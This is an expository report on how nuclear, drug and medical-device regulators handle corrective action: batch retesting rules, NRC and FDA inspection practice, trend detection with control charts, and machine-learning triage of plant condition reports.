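BioPharm International criticized the ruling, blaming "peculiar judicial conclusions" and FDA's response for turning a minor quality control problem into a major one, although it too called testing into compliance the most significant abuse of statistical methods. The ruling is weak where it discusses counts of passes, because seven passes out of eight are reassuring if the retests are all close to 99 percent, but much less so if they are all close to 90.2 percent. Wolin partly dealt with this by telling firms to read retests alongside the product's history and the batch's other results.

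### One failure and seven passes

FDA's example has the same proportions as the inspector's testimony. After a first result of 89.5 percent, the laboratory runs seven retests, and all fall between 98.8 and 99.1 percent. The retests span only 0.3 percentage points, and the lowest is 9.3 points above the original result, so ordinary measurement noise is a poor explanation for the 89.5. The low result probably has a specific cause that no one has identified.

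The quality unit might still release the batch. In the example, it has more than the retests to go on:

- The production records show no unusual events.
- The process has a good history.
- The batch's other tests, including how evenly the ingredient is spread between tablets and how fast they dissolve, agree with the passing results.

FDA accepts that the unit could conclude from all this evidence that the first result did not reflect the batch's true quality.

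The firm cannot conclude that the laboratory made an error, because it has no evidence of one. The 89.5 result therefore remains valid. The laboratory must report it with the other seven results, and the quality unit must give it full consideration. If the firm later decides that the cause was outside manufacturing, it still has to follow up in the laboratory, because a mistake that a thorough investigation missed could easily happen again.

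The firm also could not average all eight results, get 97.8 and declare a pass. FDA and the court both object to averaging failing results with passing ones, because the average hides the spread. The sets below, taken from the guidance and the ruling, all average within the range of 90 to 110.

| Results, in percent of the labelled amount | Average | What the firm should make of them |
|---|---|---|
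| 89, then 90 and 91 | 90 | The retests tend to confirm the first result |
| 80, then 85 and 105 | 90 | The results vary so much that they may not be reliable |
| 89, 89, 92 and 92 | 90.5 | Only half the tests passed, so the firm cannot release the batch without more testing |

Firms must formulate a drug to contain at least 100 percent of the labelled amount, so a result of 91 percent suggests that something may have gone wrong in the mixing, even though it passes. The drug may also weaken on the shelf and drop below the 90 percent limit before its expiry date.

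### Releasing a drug while an investigation is open

A drug maker cannot release a batch while it is still investigating the batch's quality. Wolin held that Barr could not act on a suspect batch until it knew the results of the formal investigation. Under FDA's guidance, the quality unit decides what to do with the batch at the end of the investigation, and its options depend on the findings.

If the investigation confirms the bad result, the firm should reject the batch. The regulations allow reprocessing, but the reprocessed material must meet the specifications before the firm can use it. If the investigation traces the result to a documented laboratory error, the firm sets that result aside and judges the batch on the valid results. An investigation can also end without confirming the result or finding its cause, as with the 89.5. The quality unit may then release the batch, but it should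 err on the side of caution.

FDA expects the firm to keep investigating after it rejects the batch, because whatever spoiled the tablets may also have affected the batches made before and after. The investigation should continue until the firm has dealt with any other batches or products that may be involved. The firm may also test the rejected batch as many times as it likes to find the cause, because a passing result can no longer get the batch released.

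Section 211.192 doesn't automatically put those other batches on hold or require the firm to finish every corrective action before releasing a sound batch. If the cause was a worn mixer blade, the firm might replace the blade at once and spend months revising its maintenance schedule. In the meantime, the quality unit has to judge whether the next batch is safe to release.

The deadline is shorter if the batch is already on sale. For a drug with an approved application, the firm must send FDA a field alert report within three working days of learning that a distributed batch may have failed a specification. It is exempt only if it shows within those three days that the result was invalid. The firm sends a second report when it completes the investigation.

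### The seven duties of the old device rule

Device makers had a regulation devoted to CAPA for almost thirty years. Section 820.100, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), required each manufacturer to have procedures for seven things:

1. Analysing complaints, returned products, audit reports, service records and other quality data to identify existing and potential causes of problems, with statistical methods where necessary to detect recurring ones.
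2. Investigating the cause of nonconformities in the product, the process or the quality system.
3. Identifying the action needed to correct the problem and prevent its recurrence.
4. Verifying or validating the action, to ensure that it is effective and does not adversely affect the finished device.
5. Implementing the changes in methods and procedures, and recording them.
6. Passing information about the problem to the people directly responsible for quality.
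7. Submitting relevant information on problems and actions for management review.

The manufacturer also had to document all these activities and their results.

The list covers much more than the drug rule does. A drug maker's duty under section 211.192 begins when something is wrong with a particular batch, whereas a device maker had to search its data for problems even when every device had passed. The sixth duty is easy to overlook, but if engineers find out why a pump leaks and nobody tells the assembly line, the workers may keep making the same mistake.

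The fourth duty required manufacturers to check separately that a corrective action worked and that it did not cause a new problem. Suppose patients complain that the battery door on a blood glucose meter pops open when they drop it. The manufacturer designs a stiffer latch, drops fifty meters on a hard floor, and finds that all the doors stay shut. The action looks effective, but patients with arthritis may now be unable to open the door. More drop tests would not reveal this, so the manufacturer also has to watch some of those patients try to change the battery.

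### The rule since February 2026

The part of the code that contained Section 820.100 is now blank. eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024) instead incorporates the international standard ISO 13485 by reference. A device counts as adulterated if its maker does not meet the applicable requirements.

FDA made the change mainly so that firms selling in several countries would not have to follow two similar sets of rules. *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) estimates the net saving at more than $500 million a year and says the ISO text has the same force as words printed in the regulation. American law on device CAPA is therefore in a standard that a private organisation sells, though anyone can read it online for free. The rule covers only the 2016 edition, so if ISO revises the standard, American manufacturers will continue to follow the old text until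 FDA amends the rule.

ISO 13485 divides CAPA into corrective action (clause 8.5.2) and preventive action (clause 8.5.3). Under clause 8.5.2, the manufacturer must review the problems it has had, determine their causes, decide whether it needs to act to stop them recurring, and plan and carry out any action needed. It must act without undue delay and in proportion to the effects of the problem. Clause 8.5.3 requires similar steps for problems that have not yet occurred. It would apply if the glucose meter's charging socket were working loose in laboratory tests but had never failed in use.

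Both clauses also separate the two checks that the old fourth duty combined. The manufacturer must verify that the action does not harm the device's safety or performance, or its ability to meet the regulations. It must also review whether the action worked. For the meter, the first check means having patients with arthritis try the stiff latch, and the second means seeing whether complaints about open doors stop once the new meters are in use.

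FDA considers the old and new requirements "substantially similar" overall, so a firm that already did both checks properly may have little to change. Listing the two checks separately should still help, because a manufacturer will find it harder to count one pre-launch test as both. The clearer addition, according to FDA, is a specific requirement for risk management.

If a complaint concerns a device that may have failed to meet its specifications, the manufacturer must investigate, unless it has already investigated a similar complaint. In that case, it must record why it did not investigate again. FDA proposed requiring a dated signature from everyone who approved a record, but dropped this from the final rule.

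### Releasing a device while corrective action is open

A device maker has more freedom than a drug maker to release a product with a known problem. Under the old rule, it had to keep finished devices under control until it had completed the required production activities and reviewed the data, and a designated person had signed and dated the release. These conditions applied to each lot, so an open CAPA on the same model did not block a lot's release unless it cast doubt on whether that lot met its acceptance criteria.

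The fault was in the design, so every glucose meter with the weak latch matched its specification. The four release conditions alone would not have stopped the manufacturer from shipping more of them while it worked on a better latch. ISO 13485 similarly ties release to completing planned checks on the product. A firm has to rely on its risk management to notice when a device that passes every check is no longer good enough to sell. An AI developer could face the same problem if its model passed every release test while a serious red-team finding remained open.

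The old rule let a manufacturer use a device that failed its specification if it documented a justification and had an authorised person sign it. ISO 13485 keeps a similar exception, called a concession, but only for devices that still meet regulatory requirements. A concession resembles the nuclear "use-as-is" decision. Drug makers, by contrast, must reject or reprocess a finished batch with a confirmed failure.

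### The three rules compared

The table covers the binding rules, and names guidance where it fills a gap.

| | Nuclear: Criterion XVI | Drugs: section 211.192 | Devices: ISO 13485, clauses 8.5.2 and 8.5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any condition adverse to quality | An unexplained discrepancy or a failure to meet a specification | An actual or potential nonconformity, including complaints |
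| Ranking | Ordinary or significant | None in the rule; Q10 scales effort to risk | No fixed tiers; action in proportion to the effects |
| Cause | Required for significant conditions | Thorough investigation required, but it may end without a cause | Required for actual and potential nonconformities |
| Verification | None in the rule; industry guidance adds an effectiveness review for significant conditions | None in the rule; Q10 asks firms to evaluate effectiveness | A check for new harm and a review of effectiveness |
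| Records | Condition, cause and action, for significant conditions | Every investigation, with conclusions and followup | Results of investigations and the actions taken |

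## Who decides that a problem is closed, and how independent are they?

Companies that run nuclear plants or make drugs or devices close nearly all of their problems themselves. Other employees also check each fix before any inspector sees it. The regulator sets rules for this process and later reviews a small sample of the results.

| Who checks | What they check | How many cases | Whom they answer to |
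|---|---|---|---|
| The person who did the work | That the planned action is complete | All of their own | Their supervisor |
| A reviewer or review board inside the firm | The ranking, the cause and the action taken | Every report at first screening, but mainly the significant ones after that | Plant or factory management |
| The quality or audit function | At a nuclear plant, whether the program works; at a drug maker, each batch and its investigation | A periodic sample at a plant; every batch at a drug maker | Senior management, separately from production |
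| The regulator | Whether the firm's own checks work | At a nuclear plant, seven to nine problems a year in depth, plus a team's sample every three years; at a device maker, no fixed number | The agency |

The person who did the work knows most about it but has the strongest reason to call it finished. Appendix B therefore requires a plant to have someone else inspect it.

Reviewers are usually colleagues. In the valve example, the committee, the planner and the engineers all understood the equipment, which made them good reviewers. But they worked for the same plant manager, whose budget now had to cover more frequent spring replacements.

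Quality staff are supposed to be more independent. Appendix B requires them to report to a level of management that gives them enough independence from cost and schedule, and it bars auditors from auditing areas they are directly responsible for. Their audits are periodic, so they see only some of the closed reports. A drug maker's quality unit has more control over individual cases because it can reject a batch, but it is still part of the company that wants to sell that batch.

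Only the regulator's inspectors work for someone other than the company, and they never examine most closures. If a nuclear plant opens 5,000 condition reports a year and NRC inspectors follow up nine problems in depth, they have studied about one in 550. NRC inspectors based at the plant also routinely look through new entries, but this doesn't show them whether the plant later closed each problem properly.

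### How the NRC checks a plant's program

The NRC stations at least two of these resident inspectors at each operating site and also sends specialists from its regional offices. Their instructions for checking corrective action programs are in Inspection Procedure 71152. NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), issued on September 1, is the latest version.

Some of the checking happens during other inspections. An inspector looking at fire doors, for example, spends 10 to 15 percent of the time checking whether the plant had already noticed any faulty doors, logged them and ranked them correctly. Inspectors also review trends twice a year.

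Inspectors examine individual problems most closely in the in-depth follow-ups. They choose seven to nine problems a year and spend 90 to 110 hours on them in total, or roughly 12 hours each. That should be enough time to read the cause analysis, question the engineers and inspect the equipment.

Every three years, a team of two inspectors spends 64 to 81 hours judging the program as a whole. The team leader chooses enough problems to supplement the earlier reviews. The team searches back at least five years for some of them, which helps it find slow damage such as pipe erosion.

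NRC gives inspectors five signs of good corrective action:

- The plant schedules and completes actions in a time that suits their importance to safety.
- If it defers or cancels an action, it evaluates the consequences and makes sure that something else deals with the problem.
- The completed action resolves the problem that somebody originally reported.
- The plant tracks every action meant to preclude repetition of a significant condition until it is complete.
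- It reviews whether those actions were effective, and develops new ones if they were not.

Comparing the completed action with the original report is easy to skip. If the report lists a valve's closing time as 14 seconds and the final entry records only that mechanics lubricated it, nobody has shown that the valve now closes in 10 seconds.

For a significant condition, one serious failure can count as a weakness in the program. For ordinary conditions, inspectors generally need repeated examples, and a small sample may not contain them. If a plant closed one in twenty ordinary problems wrongly and inspectors picked nine at random, they would find two or more bad closures only about 7 percent of the time. They should do better in practice because they use risk and earlier inspection reports to choose cases. But since the sample isn't random, nobody can use it to estimate what share of all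 closures is sound.

### The dispute over the team inspection

The NRC has argued about the team inspection since it began. According to *Commissioner David A. Wright's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, the inspection was annual in the 1999 pilot. Several senior inspectors objected, partly because in their experience it took two or three years to gather enough data to judge a corrective action. The NRC changed the interval to two years.

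In 2019 the NRC staff proposed lengthening the interval between inspections from two years to three, but they later withdrew the proposal and recommended keeping it at two. *Chair Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0087* (Hanson, 2022) notes that the staff found no data supporting or refuting the change, and sees no compelling reason to make it. Wright took the same lack of evidence as support for the change and voted for three years, arguing that a longer interval would save money and give corrective actions time to take effect. The Commission kept the two-year interval.

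Baran (2023), in *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0087*, also objected to a staff plan to cut the team's time from 250 hours to 180 without a safety case. The NRC kept the budget at about 250 hours when it reissued the procedure that October as *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023).

By 2026, Congress and the president had ordered the NRC to make its inspections less burdensome. In February its staff proposed cutting routine inspection hours at reactors by 38 percent and ending the team inspection held every two years (SECY-26-0014). NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) sets out the staff's case. The agency grades inspection findings by safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under Procedure 71152, more than under any other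 procedure. Twelve of these were white, and none of the 12 came from the two-yearly team inspection.

The staff argued that resident and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and in-depth follow-ups. Residents could therefore take over the team's job, and the NRC would send a team only if a plant's program gave cause for concern. The staff also acknowledged that, under the package as a whole, the NRC might miss some hidden problems without large team inspections and, with fewer hours, might be slower to notice early signs of declining performance.

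At least four of the five commissioners voted to keep the inspection team but make it smaller. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* says the staff's count "misrepresents the purpose" of the inspection, which is to judge whether a plant's own system for finding and fixing problems works. Crowell wanted inspectors from outside the site to make that judgment, although he agreed that the inspection had taken on too many extra topics over the years. In 2023 Wright had wanted fewer visits, but *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* argues that leaving the work to resident inspectors would lose a "fresh perspective". *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* favours the same smaller team, because a plant's performance in every area depends on its ability to correct problems.

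Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, feared that ending the inspection while making several other cuts could make a proactive process reactive. He asked for a review in December 2028 and another a year later, after the first three-year cycle, before anyone considered making the team optional.

The Commission announced its decision on March 25 in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). It kept the team but cut it from four members to two, changed the visits to every three years, and limited them to the corrective action program. The staff had considered this as one of six options in NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*.

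The decision let the staff set the number of inspection hours. They first budgeted 105 to 121 hours, according to *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of agency slides by Obadina and Siwy. The September version of the procedure cut this to 64 to 81 hours so that the inspection would fit into one week.

| | Before | Since September 2026 |
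|---|---|---|
| Team visit | About 250 hours every two years | 64 to 81 hours every three years |
| Team hours, averaged per year | About 125 | 21 to 27 |
| Team size | Four | Two |
| In-depth follow-ups per year | Four to eight, taking about 74 hours at a two-reactor site | Seven to nine, taking 90 to 110 hours |

The additional follow-ups make up for some of the loss. Together, the team and the follow-ups used to take about 199 hours a year and now take between 111 and 137. However, the follow-ups do not necessarily bring in anyone from outside the site, and Crowell and Wright's main reason for keeping the team was that it did.

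The inspectors' old argument that it takes two or three years to tell whether a fix works is a good reason to inspect less often, but not to make each visit shorter. If anything, a team that comes less often has more closed reports to review on each visit.

### What the 972 findings show

The staff's count is useful for comparing ways of finding problems. To discover significant failures quickly, the NRC should probably rely on people who are at the plant every day. They are likely to hear about a broken pump within hours, while a team that visits every two years will usually arrive long after someone has written up the failure.

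Even as a comparison, the count is hard to interpret because only 12 findings were White. If the team made a tenth of the 972 findings, and its findings were as likely as anyone else's to be White, there would be a 28 percent chance that none of the 12 came from the team. If it made a third, the chance would be below 1 percent, and the zero would be good evidence that the team's findings tend to be less serious.

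That still might not reflect badly on it. A team that notices that a plant closes reports without checking the cause may record several Green findings. If the plant then improves enough to avoid a White finding, the count won't include the one the team helped prevent.

The count also does not measure deterrence. A manager who expects outsiders to read the plant's closed reports has a reason to keep them in order, and any problems this prevents would not appear in the count. To measure this effect, the NRC would need to compare plants that expect a team with similar plants that do not, but every plant had the same inspection. The commissioners who defended the team had no measurement either, and relied on a plausible account of how oversight works and on caution about making many cuts at once.

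Future data may not settle the matter. White findings under this procedure have averaged about one a year nationwide, so even a doubling could look like chance for two or three years. The NRC has also changed which findings it documents. Under the new screening criteria, a problem with safety equipment generally counts as more than minor only if it actually affected the equipment's performance. If a valve must close within 10 seconds, one that takes 14 would still qualify, but one that has slowed from 6 seconds to 9 probably would not, because it has lost margin but can still do its job.

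Plants must still correct every violation, but NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* acknowledges that inspectors will document fewer findings of very low significance (Green). Some problems that used to appear in public reports will now appear only in the plant's own program, and Crowell pointed out that nobody yet knows how many. A fall in Green findings after 2026 will therefore be weak evidence that plants have improved. Crowell wanted the team to use its visits to check how plants handle problems that no longer appear in public reports.

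### People who disagree with a closure

Inspectors who study nine problems a year depend on people inside the plant to tell them about the others. A mechanic may know that the plant closed a report about a faulty valve without fixing it, but the inspectors benefit from this only if the mechanic is willing to tell them.

The NRC wants employees to be able to raise safety concerns with their managers or the agency without fear of retaliation. It can take enforcement action against a plant that discriminates against someone for doing so. It also expects plants to have a confidential way to raise concerns, independent of the employee's managers, and to check whether a proposed disciplinary action might discourage others from speaking up.

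To find out whether this works, inspectors can interview staff and long-term contractors, mostly non-supervisors. NRC's procedure suggests asking whether a supervisor has to approve a report before it enters the system, whether the person who filed the report hears what happened to it, and how management reacts when a safety concern delays the schedule.

Inspectors also look for less direct reasons why employees don't report problems. A new report may add to an already heavy workload, or the plant may have done little about the last one. Closing problems poorly can therefore lead people to report fewer of them, which might look like an improvement to outsiders.

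In his 2023 vote, Baran described the procedure's inspection as the only routine NRC inspection that examined a plant's safety culture. According to Obadina and Siwy, reviews of the plant's own audits and of whether staff feel free to speak up are now among the optional topics for the yearly follow-ups. Inspectors no longer have to do either review as part of the regular team visit, although these are the two checks from which they could learn most about the thousands of closures they never see.

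### How FDA inspects device makers now

FDA has also changed how it checks CAPA. For decades, its investigators followed a guide called the Quality System Inspection Technique, under which they reviewed CAPA in every routine device inspection. When the new device rule took effect, the agency replaced the guide with Compliance Program 7382.850, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026).

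The new program divides a quality system into six areas, including design, purchasing and management oversight, and each area into smaller elements. A first routine inspection, or one before FDA approves a high-risk device, must cover at least 22 elements, including CAPA, or 23 if the device is sterile. Most other inspections require only one element from each area. The investigator chooses these elements after considering how the firm's devices might harm patients.

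An investigator on a shorter inspection may therefore choose other elements and never open the CAPA files. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live and FDA Implements a New Medical Device Inspection* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, predicts that most investigators will keep asking for them because CAPA is so important to managing risk. The program also lacks the old technique's tables for how many records to sample.

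FDA (2026) explained at an April town hall for device makers that every inspection now touches each main part of the quality system, and that an investigator who finds something wrong can add more elements. If patients are complaining about the glucose meter's battery door, this flexibility lets a good investigator spend the day on the latch instead of working through a fixed number of unrelated files. But two investigators could sample very different numbers of closed CAPAs, so clean results from different factories are harder to compare.

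For firms in an international program in which one outside audit serves several countries' regulators, FDA normally relies on those audits instead of routine inspections. It can still inspect such a firm if an audit or other information gives it reason for concern.

### Should the regulator read internal audits?

FDA also used to let device makers withhold their internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from investigators. The reasoning was that a firm would be less thorough, or would write less down, if FDA could use its audit reports to find everything wrong with the company.

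The new device rule ended that protection. Investigators may now ask for all these documents, and King & Spalding warn manufacturers that a refusal could itself be a violation.

FDA confirmed the change in its notice announcing the rule. Auditors who check firms against ISO 13485, the standard the rule adopted, have not traditionally treated such documents as off limits. Many companies therefore already write their audit reports knowing that an outsider may read them. Even before the change, FDA could see the corrective actions that came out of an audit, even when it did not ask for the audit itself.

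This only partly answers the worry about candour. An outside auditor can refuse a firm a certificate, but FDA can ask a court to stop production, so a firm may see more risk in showing FDA a frank report. An AI developer would have to weigh the same risk before letting outside auditors read its internal red-teaming reports. But secrecy also protects careless audits. If an internal auditor approves a CAPA that plainly did not work, an investigator who sees only the CAPA may never learn that the firm's own check failed too.

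NRC inspectors can review a sample of a plant's audits and compare them with their own findings. If the auditors reported no problems in a department where the inspectors found several, the inspectors can record that as a weakness, so a plant takes a risk with a bland audit as well as with a frank one.

The NRC has recently tried to reduce the penalty plants face for being open about their own problems. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that White findings a plant identifies itself will no longer count towards the assessment that determines how closely the agency supervises the plant. Inspectors will still review the cause and the corrective action before the NRC closes the finding.

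## How do these industries notice that a problem keeps coming back?

An inspector who reads a closed report about a slow valve can judge whether the plant fixed that valve, but may not learn that it was the fourth slow valve of the year. This matters most for ordinary problems, which a nuclear plant may close without looking for a cause. If the cause remains, the problem will come back, and the plant will close the new report the same way unless somebody compares it with the earlier one.

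### From single reports to a trend

Staff first sort the reports by giving each one trend codes, usually at the initial screening. The codes cover such things as the equipment involved, the work under way and the cause, if known. Some plants write their own codes, while others use performance criteria from the industry's oversight bodies, according to *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities. A report can have several codes. If mechanics discover during maintenance that a pump has failed for the second time, the report might get codes for equipment failure, maintenance, repeat problems and work planning.

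Reviewers also need to compare the count with the amount of work done. Ten reports of wrongly fitted parts would be a good result in a month with 5,000 maintenance jobs and a bad one in a month with 500. In its construction guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute likewise tells reviewers to allow for the length of the period and the amount of work and checking done in it.

The plant then needs a threshold for what counts as a trend. The guide leaves this to the managers responsible for the work, who know it best, but this means the maintenance manager decides how many maintenance errors amount to a trend.

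When staff find an adverse trend, they enter it as a new problem, and screeners rank it like any other. In the guide's examples, an adverse trend in purchasing needs further evaluation, and is significant if it indicates a serious breakdown in the purchasing program. The plant must then find the cause, even if none of the individual reports required a cause analysis.

### A control chart

One common way to set a threshold is a control chart, which compares each month's count with a limit based on past performance. If a plant usually gets 4 reports of wrongly fitted parts per 1,000 work orders and completes 2,000 orders this month, it should expect 8 reports.

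The count will vary even if nothing has changed. If the errors are independent of one another, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. By convention, the upper limit is three standard deviations above the average:

8 + 3√8 ≈ 16.5

The plant therefore investigates if it gets 17 or more reports. In a refuelling month with 4,000 work orders, it would expect 16 reports and the limit would be 28, so 17 would not prompt an investigation.

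At the usual error rate, 17 or more reports would occur in about one month in 270. That false alarm rate is tolerable for one code, but a plant that charts 200 codes with similar counts should expect about three false alarms every four months.

The chart is also slow to detect modest changes. If the error rate rises by half, to 6 per 1,000 work orders, the chance of an alarm is about 10 percent a month, so the plant will wait ten months for one on average. Many users of control charts therefore add a second rule, such as investigating after eight months in a row above the average.

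### When people report more

Suppose mechanics fit 16 parts wrongly in a typical month but report only half of these errors, because they correct the rest on the spot. Managers then ask them to report every error, and they do. The expected number of reports doubles from 8 to 16 a month, although the mechanics are making no more mistakes than before. The chart will now signal in about 43 percent of months, and the chance of at least one signal in the first three months is about 82 percent.

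Conversely, if the mechanics make twice as many mistakes but report only a quarter of them, the chart will stay at about 8.

Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guide, a rise in reports may be an adverse trend if staff cannot easily attribute it to special work or extra checking. This is sensible, but it makes it easy for a manager to blame such activity for a rise that has another cause. It would be better to compare the reports with a measure that the activity cannot affect, such as the share of equipment that fails testing after maintenance. Mechanics run these tests on many kinds of equipment and record each result. If the share of failed tests has not changed, the extra activity probably explains the rise in reports. If it has doubled, the plant probably has a real problem. An AI developer that doubled its red team would need a similar check before concluding that its model had become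 worse.

### Signs that a count can miss

The guide lists seven signs that an adverse trend may exist. The examples here are invented.

| Sign | Example |
|---|---|
| The same deficiency recurs, and the number seems excessive or exceeds a threshold | Mechanics fit 17 parts wrongly in a month that usually has 8 such errors |
| A severe deficiency recurs | Two containment valves close slowly in one year |
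| Deficiencies increase, and special work or extra checking does not easily explain it | Reports double in a month with no campaign |
| The deficiency affects a whole program and not just one department | Mechanics, electricians and contractors all skip the same signature |
| Earlier corrective actions have not reduced the number or severity of deficiencies | Mechanics keep fitting the wrong parts after retraining |
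| Recurring deficiencies seem to share one root cause | Slow valves and worn seals all turn up in hot rooms |
| Similar deficiencies appear in several kinds of work | Designers and buyers both use outdated drawings |

A computer can easily apply a numerical threshold, but a person usually has to read the reports to notice a shared cause. If a plant has one slow valve and two worn seals in its hot rooms, no count will look unusual, but an engineer who knows the building might see at once that heat connects them.

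### How NRC inspectors look for missed trends

NRC inspectors review trends at each nuclear site twice a year, with 20 to 24 hours budgeted for the two reviews combined. The NRC instructs them to look beyond the main corrective action program to other records, such as lists of repeated repairs, equipment health reports and records of the workarounds operators use when something is faulty.

They also look for signs that plant staff have come to accept worn or faulty equipment. These include "use-as-is" decisions, relaxed acceptance criteria, shrinking safety margins and repeated work orders for the same item. Each decision may be justified. But if engineers raise the limit on a valve's closing time from 10 seconds to 12 and later to 14, a valve that takes 13 seconds now passes its test, and the number of failures could fall while the valves get slower.

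Inspectors have to consider whether problems have similar causes, and should not simply add up findings. They can record a potential trend even if it is too minor to count as an inspection finding. Since May 2026 they have also been able to document minor violations as part of the trend review, which could keep some small problems in public reports.

A six-month review may miss very slow damage, because a pipe that loses a little metal each year looks much the same after six months. The visiting team's five-year look-back is better suited to finding such damage, and it also covers boric acid deposits and ageing electronics. The NRC strengthened its reviews of long-standing problems in 2003, after the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and its inspectors had missed a corrosion trend there.

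When inspectors plan the team visit, they also check whether any department has reported no problems of its own, because its staff may be dismissing problems as too minor to report. The control chart above can't flag a month with no reports, because its lower limit, 8 − 3√8, is below zero. Yet a department that normally files 8 reports a month has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of filing none, so a month with no reports is stronger evidence of a change than a month with 17.

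If inspectors repeatedly find trends that the plant missed, they can record that as a weakness in its corrective action program. This gives the maintenance manager a reason not to set the threshold too high.

### Yearly reviews of drugs and data analysis for devices

Drug makers must look for trends even when every batch passes. Under 21 CFR 211.180(e), a firm must evaluate the quality standards of each drug at least once a year to decide whether its specifications, manufacturing or controls need to change. This evaluation, usually called the annual product review, covers a representative number of batches, both approved and rejected, along with complaints, recalls, returned or salvaged products, and investigations of discrepancies and failures.

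Suppose the average strength of a tablet falls over four quarters from 99.5 percent of the labelled amount to 98, 96.5 and 95. Every batch is within the permitted range of 90 to 110 percent, so no failed test triggers an investigation. The annual review should still catch the decline. At that rate, the average would fall below 90 percent by the end of the following year.

The annual review has some blind spots:

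- A problem that starts just after one review could go unnoticed until the next, unless the firm looks at its data more often.
- A firm that makes only four batches of a drug each year has too little data for a useful control chart.
- A worn tablet press might cause one odd result in each of five drugs, and five separate reviewers might each dismiss it.

The duty to extend an investigation to other affected drugs helps with the worn press, but only if somebody investigates one of the odd results.

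Clause 8.4 of ISO 13485 requires device makers to have documented procedures for collecting and analysing quality data. The procedures must set out appropriate methods, including statistical techniques and how far to use them, but the clause does not prescribe a chart or a threshold. The data must include customer feedback, test results, trends in products and processes, information on suppliers, audits and, where appropriate, service reports.

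A device maker also has to choose a sensible denominator for its complaint rate. If it gets 30 complaints about loose battery doors when 10,000 glucose meters are in use, the rate is 3 per 1,000. If it gets 50 complaints the next year from 20,000 meters, the rate has fallen to 2.5 per 1,000. But the firm rarely knows how many of the meters it sold are still in use.

### Separate databases and inconsistent codes

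A plant can miss a trend when the reports are in different places, for example if the 17 reports of wrongly fitted parts are split among three databases, each with its own control chart.

| Database | Usual monthly count | Upper limit | This month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action program | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Maintenance department's list | 2.5 | 7.2 | 5 |
| Testing group's log | 1.5 | 5.2 | 3 |
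| All three together | 8 | 16.5 | 17 |

Only the combined chart shows a signal. A plant that moves minor problems out of its formal program could miss such a signal unless it also combines the counts. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guide calls for periodic analysis within and across work processes.

A problem can extend beyond one site. A company that owns several plants may record some problems in a database at its head office, and NRC inspectors may check that too. The NRC's instructions give the example of problems with biodiesel fuel, which could affect several sites. The agency issued a notice about them in 2009.

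Inconsistent coding can also split reports of the same problem within one database. One screener might code a slow valve as an equipment failure, another as ageing and a third as poor maintenance. A typical American plant gets 10,000 or more new entries a year, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023), and the review of an entry can vary with the reviewer's experience and familiarity with the subject.

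The codes also change. EPRI cites the move from a 2013 set of industry codes to a 2019 set. If a new scheme splits one code into several, staff have to recode old reports or restart the affected charts without a baseline.

### Sorting reports by machine

Software could assign codes to reports faster and more consistently, but keyword searches work badly. EPRI gives the example of an operator who arrived late for training on the high-pressure safety injection system, an emergency cooling system. A search for that system's name would wrongly flag the report as a nuclear safety problem.

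Utilities and researchers have therefore tried machine learning. EPRI's survey, which the automation company Nuclearn prepared, describes projects at several unnamed utilities. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on records from the Canadian utility Ontario Power Generation. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classified events that could start an accident while a reactor is shut down.

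| Project | Task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First utility in EPRI's survey | Decide whether a problem is a condition adverse to quality, and rank its severity | 750 past reports for the initial training, with more training later | 96.9 percent accuracy on the first question, 83.1 on severity and 80.0 on getting both right |
| Second utility in EPRI's survey | Set a report's priority | The utility's past reports | About 79 percent accuracy, too low to automate the work |
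| Third utility in EPRI's survey | Apply trend codes | About 20,000 new reports a year | Fully automatic since mid-2019, with no published accuracy |
| de Costa and colleagues | Separate worker safety events from other reports | A sample of 100,000 reports, including 9,642 safety events | 29.3 percent accuracy with the first prompt, 77.1 with the last |
| Xian and colleagues | Screen out irrelevant events and sort the rest into four types | Records of events at American plants | More than 97 percent of irrelevant events screened out; 93.4 percent average accuracy on the rest |

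These accuracy figures can mislead because the important reports are usually rare. In the Ontario sample, a program that labelled every report "not safety" would have been 90 percent accurate but would have caught no safety events. GPT-4 with the last prompt caught 78 percent of them. At that rate, it would miss about 2,100 of the 9,642 safety events in the full sample, and it would wrongly flag about 20,800 other reports. An earlier prompt caught 89.3 percent and had slightly higher overall accuracy. Another utility in EPRI's survey, where fewer than 1 percent of about 410,000 reports were significant, concluded that raw accuracy was an inadequate measure of success.

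Some of GPT-4's difficulty came from the reports themselves. De Costa and colleagues found that staff tended to connect almost any problem to safety because managers used safety to decide which work came first. GPT-4 is now well out of date, and a current model would probably do better, but it would still have to separate real hazards from arguments for getting a job done sooner.

Idaho National Laboratory has also tried a method that does not depend on existing codes. *Using Automated Trending to Inform Nuclear Power Plant Compliance*, by Al Rashdan, Wilcken and colleagues, describes software that finds common topics in hundreds of thousands of condition reports from several utilities. Users can then filter the reports by a combination of topics and see whether that combination is becoming more common. This might reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to create a code for, such as failures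 in hot rooms. The results are harder to check because there is no list of correct topics to compare them with, and the laboratory's summary gives no accuracy figure.

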